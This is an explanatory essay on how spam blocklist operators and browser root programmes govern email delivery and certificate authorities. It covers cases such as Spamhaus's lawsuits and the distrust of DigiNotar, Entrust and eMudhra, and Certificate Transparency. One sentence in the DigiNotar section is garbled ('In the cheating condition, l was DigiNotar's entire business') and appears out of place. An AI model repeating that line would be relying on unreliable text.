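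A shared blocklist works by hurting people who have done nothing wrong. In 2000 MAPS listed a block of addresses belonging to Media3, a web hosting company, one of whose customers sold software for sending bulk email. According to Slashdot's *MAPS RBL Is Now Censorware*, the block also contained the website of Peacefire, a youth group that campaigned against internet filtering, and people whose networks used the list could not open the site. Media3 sued. *Federal judge denies order against Realtime Blackhole List* (McCullagh, 2001) reported that early in 2001 a federal court in Massachusetts refused to order MAPS to remove the listing. The court seriously questioned whether calling Media3 "spam-friendly" could be defamatory, because the description appeared to be accurate.

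### Lists that opened and closed

The first list worked against spammers who kept using the same addresses, so spammers switched to open relays and insecure web forms. New lists covered these too, and by 2012 more than 700 public lists were in operation.

ORBS, run by Alan Brown, concentrated on open relays, which are servers that forward mail for strangers. It looked for them by sending test messages to other people's servers, and it listed the ones it found whether or not a spammer had found them yet. Its supporters told Salon (2001) that nothing else would stop so many relays from being used. Critics considered Brown overzealous, and in 1998 his internet provider disconnected him after complaints about the tests. Another provider took him on as a customer, and ORBS lasted until 2001. Lewis and Sergeant later advised list operators not to test a server without a specific reason, such as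 a piece of spam from it, though they admitted that the community had little agreement on this.

Michelle Sullivan founded SORBS, the Spam and Open Relay Blocking System, in 2001. The security company Proofpoint later owned it and ran it for 13 years. Sullivan (2024), in *SORBS is gone*, announced that Proofpoint was retiring the list and making her redundant. The servers stopped answering on 5 June 2024. heise's *Blocked out* called the reasons vague and reported that mail administrators feared a takeover by spammers, who had been interested in the project for years. Anyone who bought a defunct list's domain could decide which mail is refused by servers that still query it.

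Levine describes how something similar happened by accident when a new owner registered an abandoned list's domain and pointed it at a web server, so that every lookup returned an answer. Other operators closed their lists by listing the entire internet, to force administrators to stop using them. Servers whose administrators had not noticed the closure then refused all mail. Every working list of addresses has an entry for 127.0.0.2 and none for 127.0.0.1, so a server can detect these failures by checking both from time to time.

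Spamhaus, which the British anti-spam campaigner Steve Linford started in 1998, outlasted ORBS and SORBS and became the most influential of the public lists.

### How often the lists are wrong

A list can miss spam (a false negative) or cause a server to refuse legitimate mail (a false positive). Sinha, Bailey and Jahanian (2008), in *Shades of Grey*, measured both on an academic network of about 7,000 machines. Over some ten days in June 2008 they collected 1,074,508 delivered messages, used the filtering program SpamAssassin to decide which were spam, and looked up the senders on four lists. About 80% of the messages were spam. Applied to 1,000 typical messages, 800 of them spam, their error rates give these results:

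| List | Spam refused, of 800 | Legitimate mail refused, of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Spamhaus | 510 | 1 |
| SpamCop | 521 | 5 |
| SORBS | 282 | 19 |
| NJABL | 13 | fewer than 1 |

The four lists together missed about 21% of the spam. Most of the missed spam came from machines that sent very few messages to the network and appeared for about a second. Of the 67,442 outside sources that no list had caught, only 100 sent 20 or more pieces of spam. SORBS had a false positive rate of 9.5%, and its entries included six of Google's mail servers. But Sinha and colleagues queried all of its sublists at once, and an administrator could have chosen a more cautious selection.

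The study's weak point is that it relied on SpamAssassin to decide which mail was spam. On four mailboxes that people had sorted by hand, SpamAssassin wrongly flagged about 0.5% of legitimate mail and missed about 5% of spam. Those error rates are good, but they are large enough to matter when the false positive rate measured for Spamhaus was 0.6%. In its usual set-up, SpamAssassin also adds points when a sender is on a blocklist, so its verdicts partly depended on the blocklists it was used to judge. When Sinha and colleagues raised the score needed to count as spam from 5.0 to 5.5, the measured rate for Spamhaus rose to 4.0%. The ranking of the lists is more trustworthy than any single figure.

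A later study found much less overlap between lists. *Reading the Tea Leaves* (2019), by Li, Dunn and colleagues, compared 47 feeds of suspect addresses between December 2017 and July 2018. Five of the feeds covered spam, and over 97% of their addresses appeared on only one of the five. In 2008, by contrast, Spamhaus and SpamCop had both caught the same 57% of spam. Both results can be true because Sinha and colleagues counted messages while Li and colleagues counted addresses, and a few widely listed addresses can send a large share of the mail. The two studies also used different feeds. Li and colleagues could not measure how much spam their feeds missed, but they checked them for addresses that nobody should block. One general feed with 10,414 new addresses included 1,040 that belonged to content delivery networks, which serve thousands of unrelated websites. It also listed a mail server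 of the shopping site Groupon.

An accurate listing can still affect the wrong person, because different people can use the same address. A provider may put many households behind one address, or give a customer an address that belonged to somebody else yesterday. In *Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse*, Ramanathan, Hossain and colleagues (2020) looked for both situations over 83 days on 151 public lists covering spam and other abuse.

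The researchers looked for addresses used by several people at once by messaging users of the file-sharing network BitTorrent and noting when two or more replied from behind the same address. They looked for addresses that changed hands in the logs of small measuring devices that volunteers keep on their home networks, and picked out networks where the address changed daily. Of 2.2 million listed addresses, 29,700 were shared and 22,700 were in ranges that changed hands, a little over 1% in each case. About 60% of the lists contained at least one shared address. Most shared addresses had only two detectable users, but one had 78. The longest listings lasted all 44 days of the second measuring period.

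These are minimums, since the method misses households without BitTorrent and regions without the measuring devices. Addresses that changed hands stayed listed for three days on average, compared with nine for all addresses, so much of this error corrected itself. Ramanathan and colleagues also surveyed 65 network operators, of whom 85% used blocklists and 59% used them to block traffic directly, without weighing other evidence. Of the 34 who answered questions about reuse, 76% thought that reassigning addresses made the lists inaccurate.

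Spammers can exploit the same churn. Companies now lease blocks of addresses to each other, and a spammer who rents one can abandon it once it is on a blocklist, leaving the next tenant with the listing. In February 2025, leased blocks were 2.89 times as likely as others to be on blocklists.

### What restrains the people who run the lists

Subscribers can check a careless blocklist operator most directly by leaving, usually by deleting one line from a configuration file. They seem slow to do so. SORBS survived for 16 years after Sinha and colleagues found that it would have refused nearly one in ten legitimate messages. When a server wrongly refuses a message, the sender gets the error, and the intended recipient may never know about the message. Lewis and Sergeant observe that users do not monitor lists well, and advise them to run trials and ask other administrators about a list before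 adopting it.

Their RFC, which came from a research group and is not binding, sets voluntary norms for people who enforce a norm on others. It says operators should publish their criteria for listing addresses and follow them. Lewis and Sergeant mention operators who made "spite listings" of people who had insulted them, and do not object as long as the published policy discloses the practice. An operator should answer a removal request within two days and must do so within seven. Many lists can safely remove any address on request, without questions, because they will quickly list it again if it keeps sending spam. Operators must not charge for removal, which Lewis and Sergeant consider close to extortion. They may charge subscribers, who have an interest in the list being accurate.

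Lawsuits were a heavier threat. In 2006 e360 Insight, an email marketing company in Chicago, and its owner David Linhardt sued Spamhaus for repeatedly listing e360's addresses. Spamhaus, then based in Britain, filed an answer and later withdrew it. According to CircleID's *Spamhaus Appeal*, Spamhaus's lawyers left the case in the middle of a hearing, and the judge granted e360 an unopposed default judgment. The court awarded $11,715,000, including $9,250,000 for customers Linhardt said he might have won, and ordered Spamhaus to stop listing him.

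When Spamhaus did not comply, e360 asked the court to hold it in contempt and to have its domain name suspended, which would have cut off every mail server that looked up addresses there. The US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois denied the motion in October 2006. In 2007 the appeals court upheld the default judgment but threw out the damages and the order because, according to FindLaw's *e360 Insight v. The Spamhaus Project* (2007), Linhardt's sworn statement alone could not establish the losses with reasonable certainty.

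Back in the lower court, e360 won $27,002. Both sides appealed, and Hamilton's (2011) ruling in *e360 Insight, et al v. Spamhaus Project* reduced the award to three dollars. Another judge on the panel, Richard Posner, had told e360's lawyer that a "fly-by-night, nothing company" could not simply claim to have lost $130 million, according to Balasubramani in *Seventh Circuit Awards e360 a Whopping $3 in Damages Against Spamhaus*. By then e360 had gone out of business.

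Spamhaus (2011) called the outcome a victory, and financially it was. But because Spamhaus had defaulted, no court decided whether it was right to call e360 a spammer, so the five-year case gave other operators no ruling to rely on. It did show that a badly handled lawsuit could produce an eight-figure judgment against a non-profit group on the word of the man it had listed.

Others have retaliated without going to court. In March 2013, after a dispute over Spamhaus's listing of Cyberbunker, a Dutch hosting company, attackers sent small DNS queries to thousands of badly configured servers and forged Spamhaus's address as the sender, so the servers sent their much larger answers to Spamhaus. Cloudflare, which Spamhaus had called in to absorb the traffic, reported a peak of about 300 gigabits per second, then the largest such attack publicly reported. The following month, Spanish police arrested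 Sven Olaf Kamphuis, who had spoken to the press for the attackers' side. Spamhaus kept operating, but an attack on that scale would have shut down a list run by a few volunteers with no such help.

### Whether anyone gave them the right

The legal scholar David Post, in *Of Black Holes and Decentralized Law Making in Cyberspace* (2000), described MAPS as the coordinator of "a kind of group boycott" and asked how far people could and should rely on such boycotts to deal with spam. He was broadly in favour of them. In *What Larry Doesn't Get*, a review published the same year, he defended the MAPS list against the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who had called its makers vigilantes. Post thought that uncoordinated decisions by many networks, each free to use the list or not, were a perfectly reasonable way to make internet policy.

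Lessig had made the charge in a 1998 column, which Stanford CIS's *The Spam Wars* (2001) summarises. He predicted a war between the vigilantes and the internet providers that resisted them. In eWeek's *A Bounty on Spammers* (2002), he called the list makers well-meaning but objected that an "automated boycott" could send a company's mail into a black hole. He preferred a law requiring spammers to label their messages, with a reward for anyone who tracked down those who did not.

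Vixie answered on the network operators' mailing list that a vigilante takes the law into his own hands without the consent of the people affected. This is a fair defence for subscribers, since each of them chose the list, but it does not cover Peacefire or customers whose providers adopted a list without telling them. The programmer Paul Graham argued in *The Destiny of Blacklists* (2005) that even subscribers had not really consented, because most of them believed they were getting a list of spam sources, while MAPS had begun to include servers it knew had sent no spam, to put pressure on their owners.

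Graham's complaint is about disclosure, and a list operator could meet it by publishing its policy, as Lewis and Sergeant recommend. The harm to bystanders is harder to remove because it pushes providers to act. A list that named only proven sources of spam would be easier to defend, but spammers could evade it more easily.

Much of Post's case depends on whether administrators can stop using a list they disagree with. In 1999 an administrator who disliked the RBL could choose another list or none. Senders have less choice, since they cannot take themselves off a list and can only persuade its operator to remove them or thousands of its users to stop using it. They have even less when most of their recipients use the same mail service.

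### The rules of the large mailbox providers

Gmail alone has well over a billion users, which gives Google more control over what mail gets delivered than any single mail server had in 1997. In October 2023 Google and Yahoo announced requirements for bulk senders, which took effect in February 2024. Google applied them to anyone who sent about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts, while Yahoo set no fixed threshold.

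Bulk senders have to prove which domain their mail comes from, using three existing standards. SPF lets a domain's owner publish the addresses of the servers that may send its mail. DKIM adds a digital signature that the receiver can check. DMARC links those checks to the address the reader sees, and lets the owner say what receivers should do with mail that fails. Marketing messages also need a one-click way to unsubscribe. The share of messages that recipients report as spam has to stay below 0.3%, and Google advises keeping it below 0.1%.

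These requirements tie a sender's reputation to its domain rather than its IP address. A spammer can rent a new block of IP addresses, but a company that wants people to recognise its name cannot keep changing its domain. The requirements also rely on recipients' complaints to judge senders, instead of on the judgment of someone like Vixie. Google reported that Gmail users received 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024. That figure is a better measure of compliance than of spam, since a spammer can register a domain and authenticate it properly.

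Microsoft followed in May 2025 with SPF, DKIM and DMARC requirements for domains that send more than 5,000 messages a day to its consumer services, including Outlook.com and Hotmail. It had planned to put failing mail in the junk folder first, but decided shortly before the deadline to reject it. Google enforced its rules more gradually. In February 2024 it began to return temporary errors for a small part of the failing mail, and in April it started rejecting some of it. Since November 2025 it has enforced the rules more strictly, with both temporary and permanent rejections.

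The providers publish these requirements, and Google lets senders check their own compliance and complaint rates. But the rest of their filtering is private, and Lewis and Sergeant's guidance on reasons, removal and prompt replies covers only public lists. A sender on a public list could once ask individual administrators for an exception. If Gmail rejects his mail, he can comply or appeal to Google.

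## How browser makers hold certificate authorities to the rules

Browser makers have an unusually strong hold over certificate authorities (CAs) because website owners want a certificate that works for all their visitors. A CA whose certificates a major browser rejects can therefore sell few of them, whereas a sender whom Gmail rejects can still write to everyone who uses another mail service. Browser makers have used this power to push several companies out of the business.

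### What a certificate does

When a browser opens an https address, it encrypts the connection. Encryption is useless if an impostor has intercepted the request and is answering it, so the browser also needs evidence of whom it has reached. That evidence is a certificate, a small file that contains the site's name and public key and is digitally signed by a certificate authority (CA). The site's owner keeps the matching private key secret. Before signing, the CA checks that the applicant controls the site, for instance by asking the applicant to add a random value to the domain's DNS records.

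The browser then works through a chain:

1. The server sends its certificate, usually with an intermediate certificate, and signs part of the exchange with its private key, which proves that it holds the key.
2. The browser checks that the name in the certificate matches the address and that the certificate has not expired.
3. It uses the public key in the intermediate certificate to check the signature on the site's certificate, and the public key in the CA's root certificate to check the signature on the intermediate.
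4. It looks for that root in its root store, the list of CAs that the browser or operating system accepts.
5. If the root is there, the page opens. If it is not, or if an earlier check fails, the browser shows a full-page warning.

A CA keeps the root's private key offline and signs everyday certificates with the keys of its intermediates. It can then replace an intermediate without asking every browser maker to change its list of trusted roots.

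### Any CA can vouch for almost any site

A CA in the root store can sign a certificate for any site in the world, with a few exceptions, such as government CAs that some browser makers limit to their own country's domains. Even if a bank buys its certificate from a careful CA, browsers will accept without a warning a forged one signed by a careless CA. Domain owners can publish a DNS record that names the CAs they use, and CAs must check it before they sign. But browsers do not check the record, so it offers no protection once an attacker controls a CA.

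If a root store lists 50 CAs, and each independently has a 1% chance per year of letting an attacker forge certificates, the chance that at least one fails in a given year is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. These figures are hypothetical, but the risk grows with the number of CAs because one with few customers can do as much damage as one with many.

Google requires every CA in Chrome's root store to bring users more value than risk, according to its *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024). A small CA poses about as much risk as a large one but provides much less value, so its inclusion is hard to justify.

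### Who writes the rules and who enforces them

CAs and browser makers write their common rules through the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary association. Its Baseline Requirements, which took effect in July 2012, specify how a CA must check applicants, what a certificate may contain, how long it may last and when the CA must revoke it (cancel it before it expires).

Members change the requirements by ballot. A ballot passes if at least two-thirds of the CAs' votes and more than half of the browser makers' votes are in favour, ignoring abstentions. Formally, either group can block a change.

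Four separate root programmes, run by Mozilla (the maker of Firefox), Google, Apple and Microsoft, can punish certificate authorities. Each publishes its own policy, which requires compliance with the Baseline Requirements and adds conditions. The CA/Browser Forum itself does not punish anyone, and the Taiwanese company Chunghwa Telecom still voted in its *Ballot SC102* (2026) after Chrome stopped accepting new certificates from the company in August 2025. Many Linux distributions and other programs copy Mozilla's list of trusted authorities, so its decisions affect much more than Firefox.

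Root programmes learn about violations from outside auditors, who examine each CA every year, and from researchers who search the public logs of certificates described in the next section. CAs must also report their own mistakes on Bugzilla, Mozilla's public bug tracker, explaining what went wrong, how many certificates it affected and what will change. Anyone can read these reports and ask questions, and staff of rival CAs often do.

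The reports cover even trivial lapses. In one report on Mozilla Bugzilla, the Indian CA eMudhra admitted to registering some intermediate certificates in a shared database more than two months after creating them, although Google's policy allowed only seven days. Google's staff noticed the lapse in November 2025, over a year after eMudhra had corrected it.

Some removals are based on age and are not punishments. Mozilla stops trusting a root for websites once its key is more than 15 years old, and its *CA/Root CA Lifecycles* gives the schedule for retiring older roots.

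### Apple overrules a vote

The struggle over how long a certificate may last shows how much the Forum's ballots are worth when browser makers disagree with the result.

A certificate records what was true on the day a CA signed it. If a domain changes hands, the previous owner may still hold a valid certificate for it and could impersonate the new owner. In 2019 a faulty check of an applicant could also do harm for about four and a half years, because a CA could rely on the check for up to 825 days and then sign a certificate valid for another 825. Browser makers wanted certificates to expire sooner, but CAs had to deal with customers who replaced certificates by hand and would have to do it more often.

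A proposal for one-year certificates had failed in 2017, as Helme recalls in *Ballot SC22 Reduce Certificate Lifetimes*. In 2019 Ryan Sleevi of Google tried again with a 398-day limit. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019) records that all seven browser makers that voted supported it. Eleven CAs voted for it, 20 voted against and two abstained, so the proposal fell ten votes short.

Chris Bailey of Entrust, one of the oldest CAs, objected in *Ballot SC22* (2019) that the ballot came without a comprehensive security analysis. He also cited polls of certificate customers, including one by the CA DigiCert in which 81% of respondents opposed the change and 70% used no automation to replace certificates. The polls are good evidence that the change would be a nuisance for customers, but poor evidence about security, because the people at risk from a forged certificate are mostly visitors to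 websites, whom the CAs did not poll.

In February 2020 Apple announced at a Forum meeting in Bratislava that its devices would reject certificates issued on or after 1 September that lasted more than 398 days. Entrust's *Apple announces 398 day maximum certificate lifetime* (2020) warned that Apple might also distrust the root of a CA that broke the limit. In May a CA employee asked Apple on the Forum's mailing list to put that threat in writing, since nobody could infer it from the published announcement (Santoni, *Upcoming limits on trusted certificates*, 2020).

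Apple could do this alone because the strictest major browser effectively sets the limit for all of them. An online shop that wants customers with iPhones cannot use a certificate that Safari rejects, even if every other browser would accept it for two years. Google and Mozilla adopted the same limit, and within months the Forum had added the limit its CAs had voted down to its requirements.

| From | Longest certificate allowed | How the limit came about |
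|---|---|---|
| July 2012 | 60 months | first Baseline Requirements |
| April 2015 | 39 months | first Baseline Requirements |
| March 2018 | 825 days | Forum ballot in 2017 |
| September 2020 | 398 days | Apple's decision, after the failed ballot |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days | Forum ballot in 2025 |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | Forum ballot in 2025 |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | Forum ballot in 2025 |

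In 2025 Apple proposed the last three cuts to the maximum certificate lifetime, which will fall to 47 days by 2029. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records 25 CAs in favour, none against and five abstaining, and yes votes from Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla. The ballot also cuts the time for which a CA may reuse a domain check to 10 days by the same year. A certificate based on a faulty check could then remain valid for at most 57 days after that check.

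At least six of the CAs that had voted no in 2019, including GoDaddy and GlobalSign, voted yes this time, and three others, including Entrust, abstained. The new schedule was gentler because it spread the change over four years. *TLS Certificate Lifetimes Will Officially Reduce to 47 Days* (Davidson, 2025) describes several drafts that took in comments from CAs and their customers. Automation had also spread. But CAs had seen in 2020 that voting no did not stop a browser maker from shortening certificate lifetimes, and Google had already been promoting a limit of 90 days. For many CAs, a negotiated schedule was probably better than one that a browser maker announced.

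In a statement quoted in AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days*, the Taiwanese CA TWCA said it had abstained out of fear that sites unable to automate would give up https, because browsers treated an unencrypted site more gently than one with an expired certificate. Chrome has since begun to warn people before it opens unencrypted connections, which removes some of that advantage.

The first step took effect on schedule. The CA SSL.com reports in an update to *398-Day Browser Limit for SSL/TLS Certificates Begins September 1, 2020* that it has issued 198-day certificates since 11 March 2026, four days before it was required to.

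Browser makers still set deadlines of their own. On 3 December 2026, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) gave CAs and website owners 102 days' notice that from 15 March 2027 Chrome intends to reject every certificate whose chain includes a CA key of a common type called P-256. Google wants to speed up the web's move to cryptography that quantum computers cannot break.

### DigiNotar

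DigiNotar was a small Dutch certificate authority whose customers included the Dutch government. In the summer of 2011 an intruder got into its systems and signed certificates for sites including Google's. DigiNotar noticed in July and revoked the forged certificates it found, but did not tell the browser makers.

The forged Google certificate came to light at the end of August, when an Iranian Gmail user saw a warning in Chrome and asked about it on a Google help forum. Chrome had a built-in list of the keys allowed for Google's own sites, so it rejected a certificate that other browsers accepted. The Dutch security firm Fox-IT, which investigated the break-in, counted 531 forged certificates. It also found that about 300,000 internet addresses, more than 99% of them in Iran, had contacted DigiNotar's servers to check the status of the forged Google certificate, so someone had apparently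 been reading the email of many Iranians.

Google, Microsoft and Mozilla moved to block DigiNotar within days of the warning. Mozilla did so because DigiNotar had kept quiet for weeks, nobody knew how many forged certificates existed, and attackers were using them. Mozilla at first exempted the certificates DigiNotar issued for the Dutch state, at the government's request, but dropped the exemption within days, after the government also lost confidence in the company. DigiNotar went bankrupt in September.

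In the cheating condition, l was DigiNotar's entire business. Its managers still did not disclose the breach in July, perhaps because they expected to lose everything if they confessed and thought they might lose nothing if they kept quiet. Such a severe penalty gives a CA a reason to hide a serious failure, so root programmes treat concealment as a separate offence, often a worse one than the mistake.

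### Entrust

Entrust lost browser makers' trust without any known attack. Ristić (2024), in *Entrust in Trouble*, traced its persistent problems to 2020. In March 2024 Entrust learned that more than 26,000 of its certificates lacked a web link that the rules then required. The omission put nobody at risk, but the rules gave Entrust five days to revoke the certificates. Entrust at first declined to revoke them and kept issuing more. Questions on Bugzilla brought up other mistakes and earlier promises to improve. In May Mozilla published a summary of the incidents and asked Entrust for an explanation.

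Google announced its decision on 27 June 2024, a few hours after Ristić's newsletter appeared. It cited six years of compliance failures, broken promises to improve and a lack of measurable progress. Chrome would reject Entrust certificates issued after 11 November. Apple and Mozilla soon followed, with cut-off dates of 15 and 30 November.

Todd Wilkinson, Entrust's chief executive, told customers that the events had "no security implications", in a statement reproduced in Red Sift's *Google will no longer trust Entrust certificates from October 2024*. He seems to have been right on that narrow point, because nobody has shown that an Entrust certificate helped an attacker. But Google's reasoning did not depend on evidence of an attack. Browser makers cannot see how a CA guards its keys, but they can see how it responds after publicly breaking a rule. A CA that will not revoke certificates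 on time over a missing link may also fail to do so when a key leaks.

Google also designed the exclusion to avoid disrupting Entrust's customers. Certificates issued before the cut-off kept working until they expired, so a site owner who bought one on the last day had until December 2025 to find another CA. Chrome uses timestamps from the public logs to decide which certificates are old enough, because a CA could write an earlier date into the certificate itself, as some had already done to get around deadlines.

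The phase-out matters because a punishment that breaks thousands of websites also hurts the browser maker, since people who see a warning on their bank's website may try another browser. Google and Mozilla had phased out Symantec, a much larger CA, in a similar way. Shorter certificate lifetimes will make these removals faster. Under the 2029 limit, the last certificate from an excluded CA will expire within 47 days.

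Entrust's rivals gained from its loss of browser trust. Sectigo's *Google to distrust Entrust SSL/TLS certificates* (2024) listed Entrust's failures, including extremely late revocations, and invited Entrust's customers to get in touch. In 2025 Sectigo took over Entrust's public certificate business. Competitors who stand to win an authority's customers have good reason to read its incident reports closely, which makes lapses more likely to be detected. They also have a motive to exaggerate those lapses.

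### Chunghwa Telecom, Netlock and eMudhra

In May 2025 Google announced that Chrome would reject new certificates from Chunghwa Telecom and from Netlock, a Hungarian CA, after 31 July. The issuer names that Google told website owners to look for included that of Taiwan's cabinet, so being close to a government did not protect Chunghwa Telecom. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, which has the same main title as its post on Entrust, cites compliance failures, unmet commitments and no measurable progress, in nearly the same words as that post. It does not list the failures, so a reader who wants to judge the decision has to go through the incident reports. Unmitigated Risk's *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* describes the news as another case of CAs failing to learn from those before them.

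A far more dangerous failure came to light in October 2026. A CA's private key should be an enormous random number, but a researcher found that eight of eMudhra's intermediate keys were tiny. One was four, and others were 56 and 115 (Greig, 2026, *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident*). With this type of key, anyone can compute the public key from the private one, so an attacker only had to try one, two, three and four to find a match. The attacker could then impersonate any website.

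eMudhra had created the keys in April 2025 in a ceremony with a faulty step. They went unnoticed for 18 months and survived two independent audits. When Google's staff caught the company's late database entries in November 2025, the weak keys were already seven months old. Paperwork is easy to check and had been checked, while nobody seems to have tried the first few hundred numbers.

Jackson reported in *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates* that Mozilla received the report at 20:06 UTC on 17 October and had blocked the certificates in Firefox by 22:59. Chrome blocked them the same day, Apple on 19 October and Microsoft on 20 October, according to *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026). eMudhra's chairman said that the company revoked the certificates within 14 hours of the discovery and that nobody had misused them.

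On 22 October eMudhra (2026) announced that it would leave the web certificate business, which brought in about 1% of its revenue. Its shares fell 20% that day, according to the Free Press Journal's *eMudhra Exits Global SSL/TLS Certificate Business After Security Flaw*. Investors evidently feared that the failure would hurt the company's other products, such as electronic signatures. A certificate authority that also sells other trust services can lose business outside the market that browser makers control.

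Leaving did not end the matter. In *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store*, the Chrome Root Program complained that eMudhra had not answered questions about how it handled its other keys, and set 16 November as the cut-off for new certificates from its last root in Chrome.

Browser makers' influence is limited, however, because servers, embedded devices and programming tools carry their own lists of trusted CAs, and many never check for revocations. The compromised intermediates were not due to expire until April 2040. In late October, Cloudflare's *4 real?* (2026) looked for attempts to use the weak keys and for systems that still accepted them, and found that part of the internet was still exposed.

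### The norm CAs keep least well

A CA must revoke a certificate within 24 hours in the most serious cases, such as a stolen key or a faulty check of who controls the domain, and within five days in most others. CAs have broken this rule more openly than any other important one. In incident reports, they repeatedly explain that customers install certificates by hand, that some customers freeze all system changes in busy seasons, and that cutting off a hospital or an airline would do more harm than leaving a certificate with a formal error in place.

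Delaying a revocation pleases a paying customer, and a CA is rarely penalised for a single delay. Root programmes have few penalties between public criticism and exclusion, which is far too heavy for one late revocation. Exclusion becomes a real threat only when delays accumulate, as they did for Entrust.

A CA that intends to comply may still be unable to, as DigiCert found in July 2024. It discovered that a program had left out an underscore in some of the random values it used to check who controlled a domain. The underscore keeps the value from matching a name that an outsider could register on a shared service. DigiCert saw little practical risk, but the 24-hour rule covers faulty domain checks, so on 29 July it told 6,807 customers to replace 83,267 certificates within a day.

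Alegeus, a company whose software handles American health benefit accounts, said it could not replace its certificates in time and went to a federal court in Utah. The judge issued a temporary order that barred DigiCert from revoking Alegeus's certificates. DigiCert then gave other customers with critical systems until 3 August. The order did not bind browser makers, so Google could have blocked the same certificates in Chrome that afternoon. Enforcing the rule about underscores in this way would have broken health plans' websites.

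Browser makers can miss deadlines too. Microsoft runs both a root programme and a CA, and in 2025 the CA reported in Mozilla Bugzilla's *Microsoft PKI Services* that it had missed the five-day deadline. A commenter pointed to Entrust's removal and asked whether Microsoft simply hoped to remain trusted. He added that Microsoft could not blame slow customers because it held all the private keys itself.

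CAs that do meet the deadline make extra work for the administrators who use their certificates. In July 2026 the Greek CA HARICA twice found that it had issued certificates in breach of its own policy. CESNET, which runs the Czech academic network, warned administrators in *Information on HARICA Incidents* that some of them would have to replace certificates they had just renewed because of the first mistake.

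Even prompt revocation protects people only if their browsers learn about it, and checking each certificate's status as a page loads is slow and unreliable. The 2025 ballot gives this as a reason for shorter lifetimes. A 47-day certificate stops working after 47 days even if the CA, the customer or a judge objects. Browser makers are replacing the CAs' promise to revoke on time, which CAs often broke, with an expiry date that the browser checks itself. Customers who have to replace certificates every month and a half will also need to automate the job, which makes a 24-hour deadline much less of a burden. Mozilla has also required CAs to prepare and test plans for revoking large numbers of certificates at once.

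### A handful of unelected companies

CESNET says Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla primarily control the Forum. Feisty Duck's *Web PKI Ditches TLS Client Authentication* likewise says that Apple, Chrome and Mozilla largely drive the system, though it considers the result by far the best managed of its kind. Nobody elected these companies, and website owners, who pay for the changes, have no vote in the Forum. A CA removed from a browser maker's list of trusted CAs has no independent body to appeal to.

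Browser makers aren't neutral toward the certificate authorities (CAs) they oversee. Google runs a CA that competes with those it judges. Its CA offers free, automated certificates, so shorter certificate lifetimes suit it better than they suit CAs whose customers still replace certificates by hand. About two-thirds of people who browse the web use Chrome, so a decision by Google alone can put a CA out of business. Mozilla is a less independent check than it looks, because it gets most of its income from a search deal with Google.

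The best argument for letting browser makers enforce the rules is that they have a reason to protect website visitors, who may blame the browser if an attacker reads their email. CAs lack this interest. Their customers are website owners, who want cheap and convenient certificates, while a forged certificate would harm visitors who never chose the CA and have usually never heard of it. Browser makers represent the public poorly, but the 2019 polls suggest that CAs and website owners would do worse.

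Publicity also constrains browser makers more than it constrains Gmail's filtering, because the incident reports are open and anyone can compare a decision with the record behind it. In Entrust's case, three root programmes with different commercial interests reached the same conclusion. This is moderately good evidence that the decision was fair, but not conclusive, because Apple and Mozilla knew what Google had decided before they announced their own decisions.

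Governments have been less willing to accept browser makers' power over certificate authorities. After the eMudhra failure, India's technology ministry opened an investigation, but it also defended the company and accused some social media accounts of fearmongering. eMudhra was one of very few Indian certificate authorities that browsers had accepted. The European Union went further and passed a law on the matter.

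### Article 45

In 2024 the EU revised eIDAS, its regulation on electronic identification. Article 45 requires browser makers to recognise qualified certificates for website authentication and to display the site owner's identity recorded in them. National supervisors oversee the CAs that issue these certificates, and the regulation bars mandatory requirements for the certificates beyond its own. Supporters wanted people to see which legal entity was responsible for a site, and did not want a few American companies to decide which European CAs could operate.

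Hundreds of security researchers signed an open letter against the draft in 2023. They feared that a government could pressure a CA in its own country to sign forged certificates, and that browser makers would have to keep accepting that CA. The preamble to the final text addresses some of these concerns by preserving browser makers' freedom to protect the security of connections as they see fit. This allows them to show the website owner's identity from a qualified certificate while relying for encryption on an ordinary certificate from a CA in their own root store.

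The regulation also lets a browser maker take precautionary measures when it has substantiated concerns about a security breach or a loss of integrity affecting identified certificates. The browser maker must notify the European Commission, the national supervisor, the CA and the certificate's owner. If the supervisor investigates and leaves the CA's qualified status in place, it can ask the browser maker to lift the measures.

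DigiNotar would have fitted this exception easily, since Google had a forged certificate as evidence. Entrust would have been much harder to exclude, because Google's complaint was about six years of conduct, with no breach and no particular certificate that endangered anyone. A supervisor could reasonably have replied that the certificates were sound. How much Article 45 weakens browser makers therefore depends on whether it covers only how browsers display an owner's identity or also whether they accept the connection. If it covers both, browser makers in Europe could still react to attacks but would lose much of their power to remove a CA before one happens.

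## How public certificate logs expose rule-breaking

Browser makers can punish a certificate authority (CA) only for breaches they know about. In 2011 a forged certificate left almost no trace outside the CA that signed it, because the attacker showed it to the people he was spying on and not to the site's real owner. The built-in list of keys that exposed DigiNotar covered few sites besides Google's. Carelessly issued certificates were even harder to find because nobody was using them in attacks. Symantec, then one of the largest CAs, signed test certificates for other people's domains from April 2009 to September 2015, and for most of that time outsiders had no practical way to find out.

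Certificate Transparency (CT) closes much of this gap. Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013) proposed in *Certificate Transparency*, also published as RFC 6962, that certificate authorities (CAs) enter their certificates in public logs and that browsers eventually refuse any certificate that is not logged.

### From the CA to the browser

1. The CA prepares a precertificate, which has the same contents as the certificate it intends to sign, plus a marker that makes browsers reject it. It sends the precertificate to one or more logs, with the chain of certificates up to its root.
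2. Each log checks that the chain leads to a root on its published list. This keeps out junk and ties every entry to a CA.
3. The log immediately returns a signed certificate timestamp, which is its operator's promise to add the entry within a fixed period.
4. The CA puts the timestamps into the final certificate and signs it.
5. The browser checks the timestamps with the logs' public keys and refuses the certificate if they are missing. Many browsers require timestamps from at least two logs.
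6. Each log adds the entry to its records within the promised period.

A CA that signs a precertificate without the domain owner's permission has broken the rules even if it never signs the final version. Otherwise a CA could log a precertificate, see whether anyone objected, and then deny having issued the certificate.

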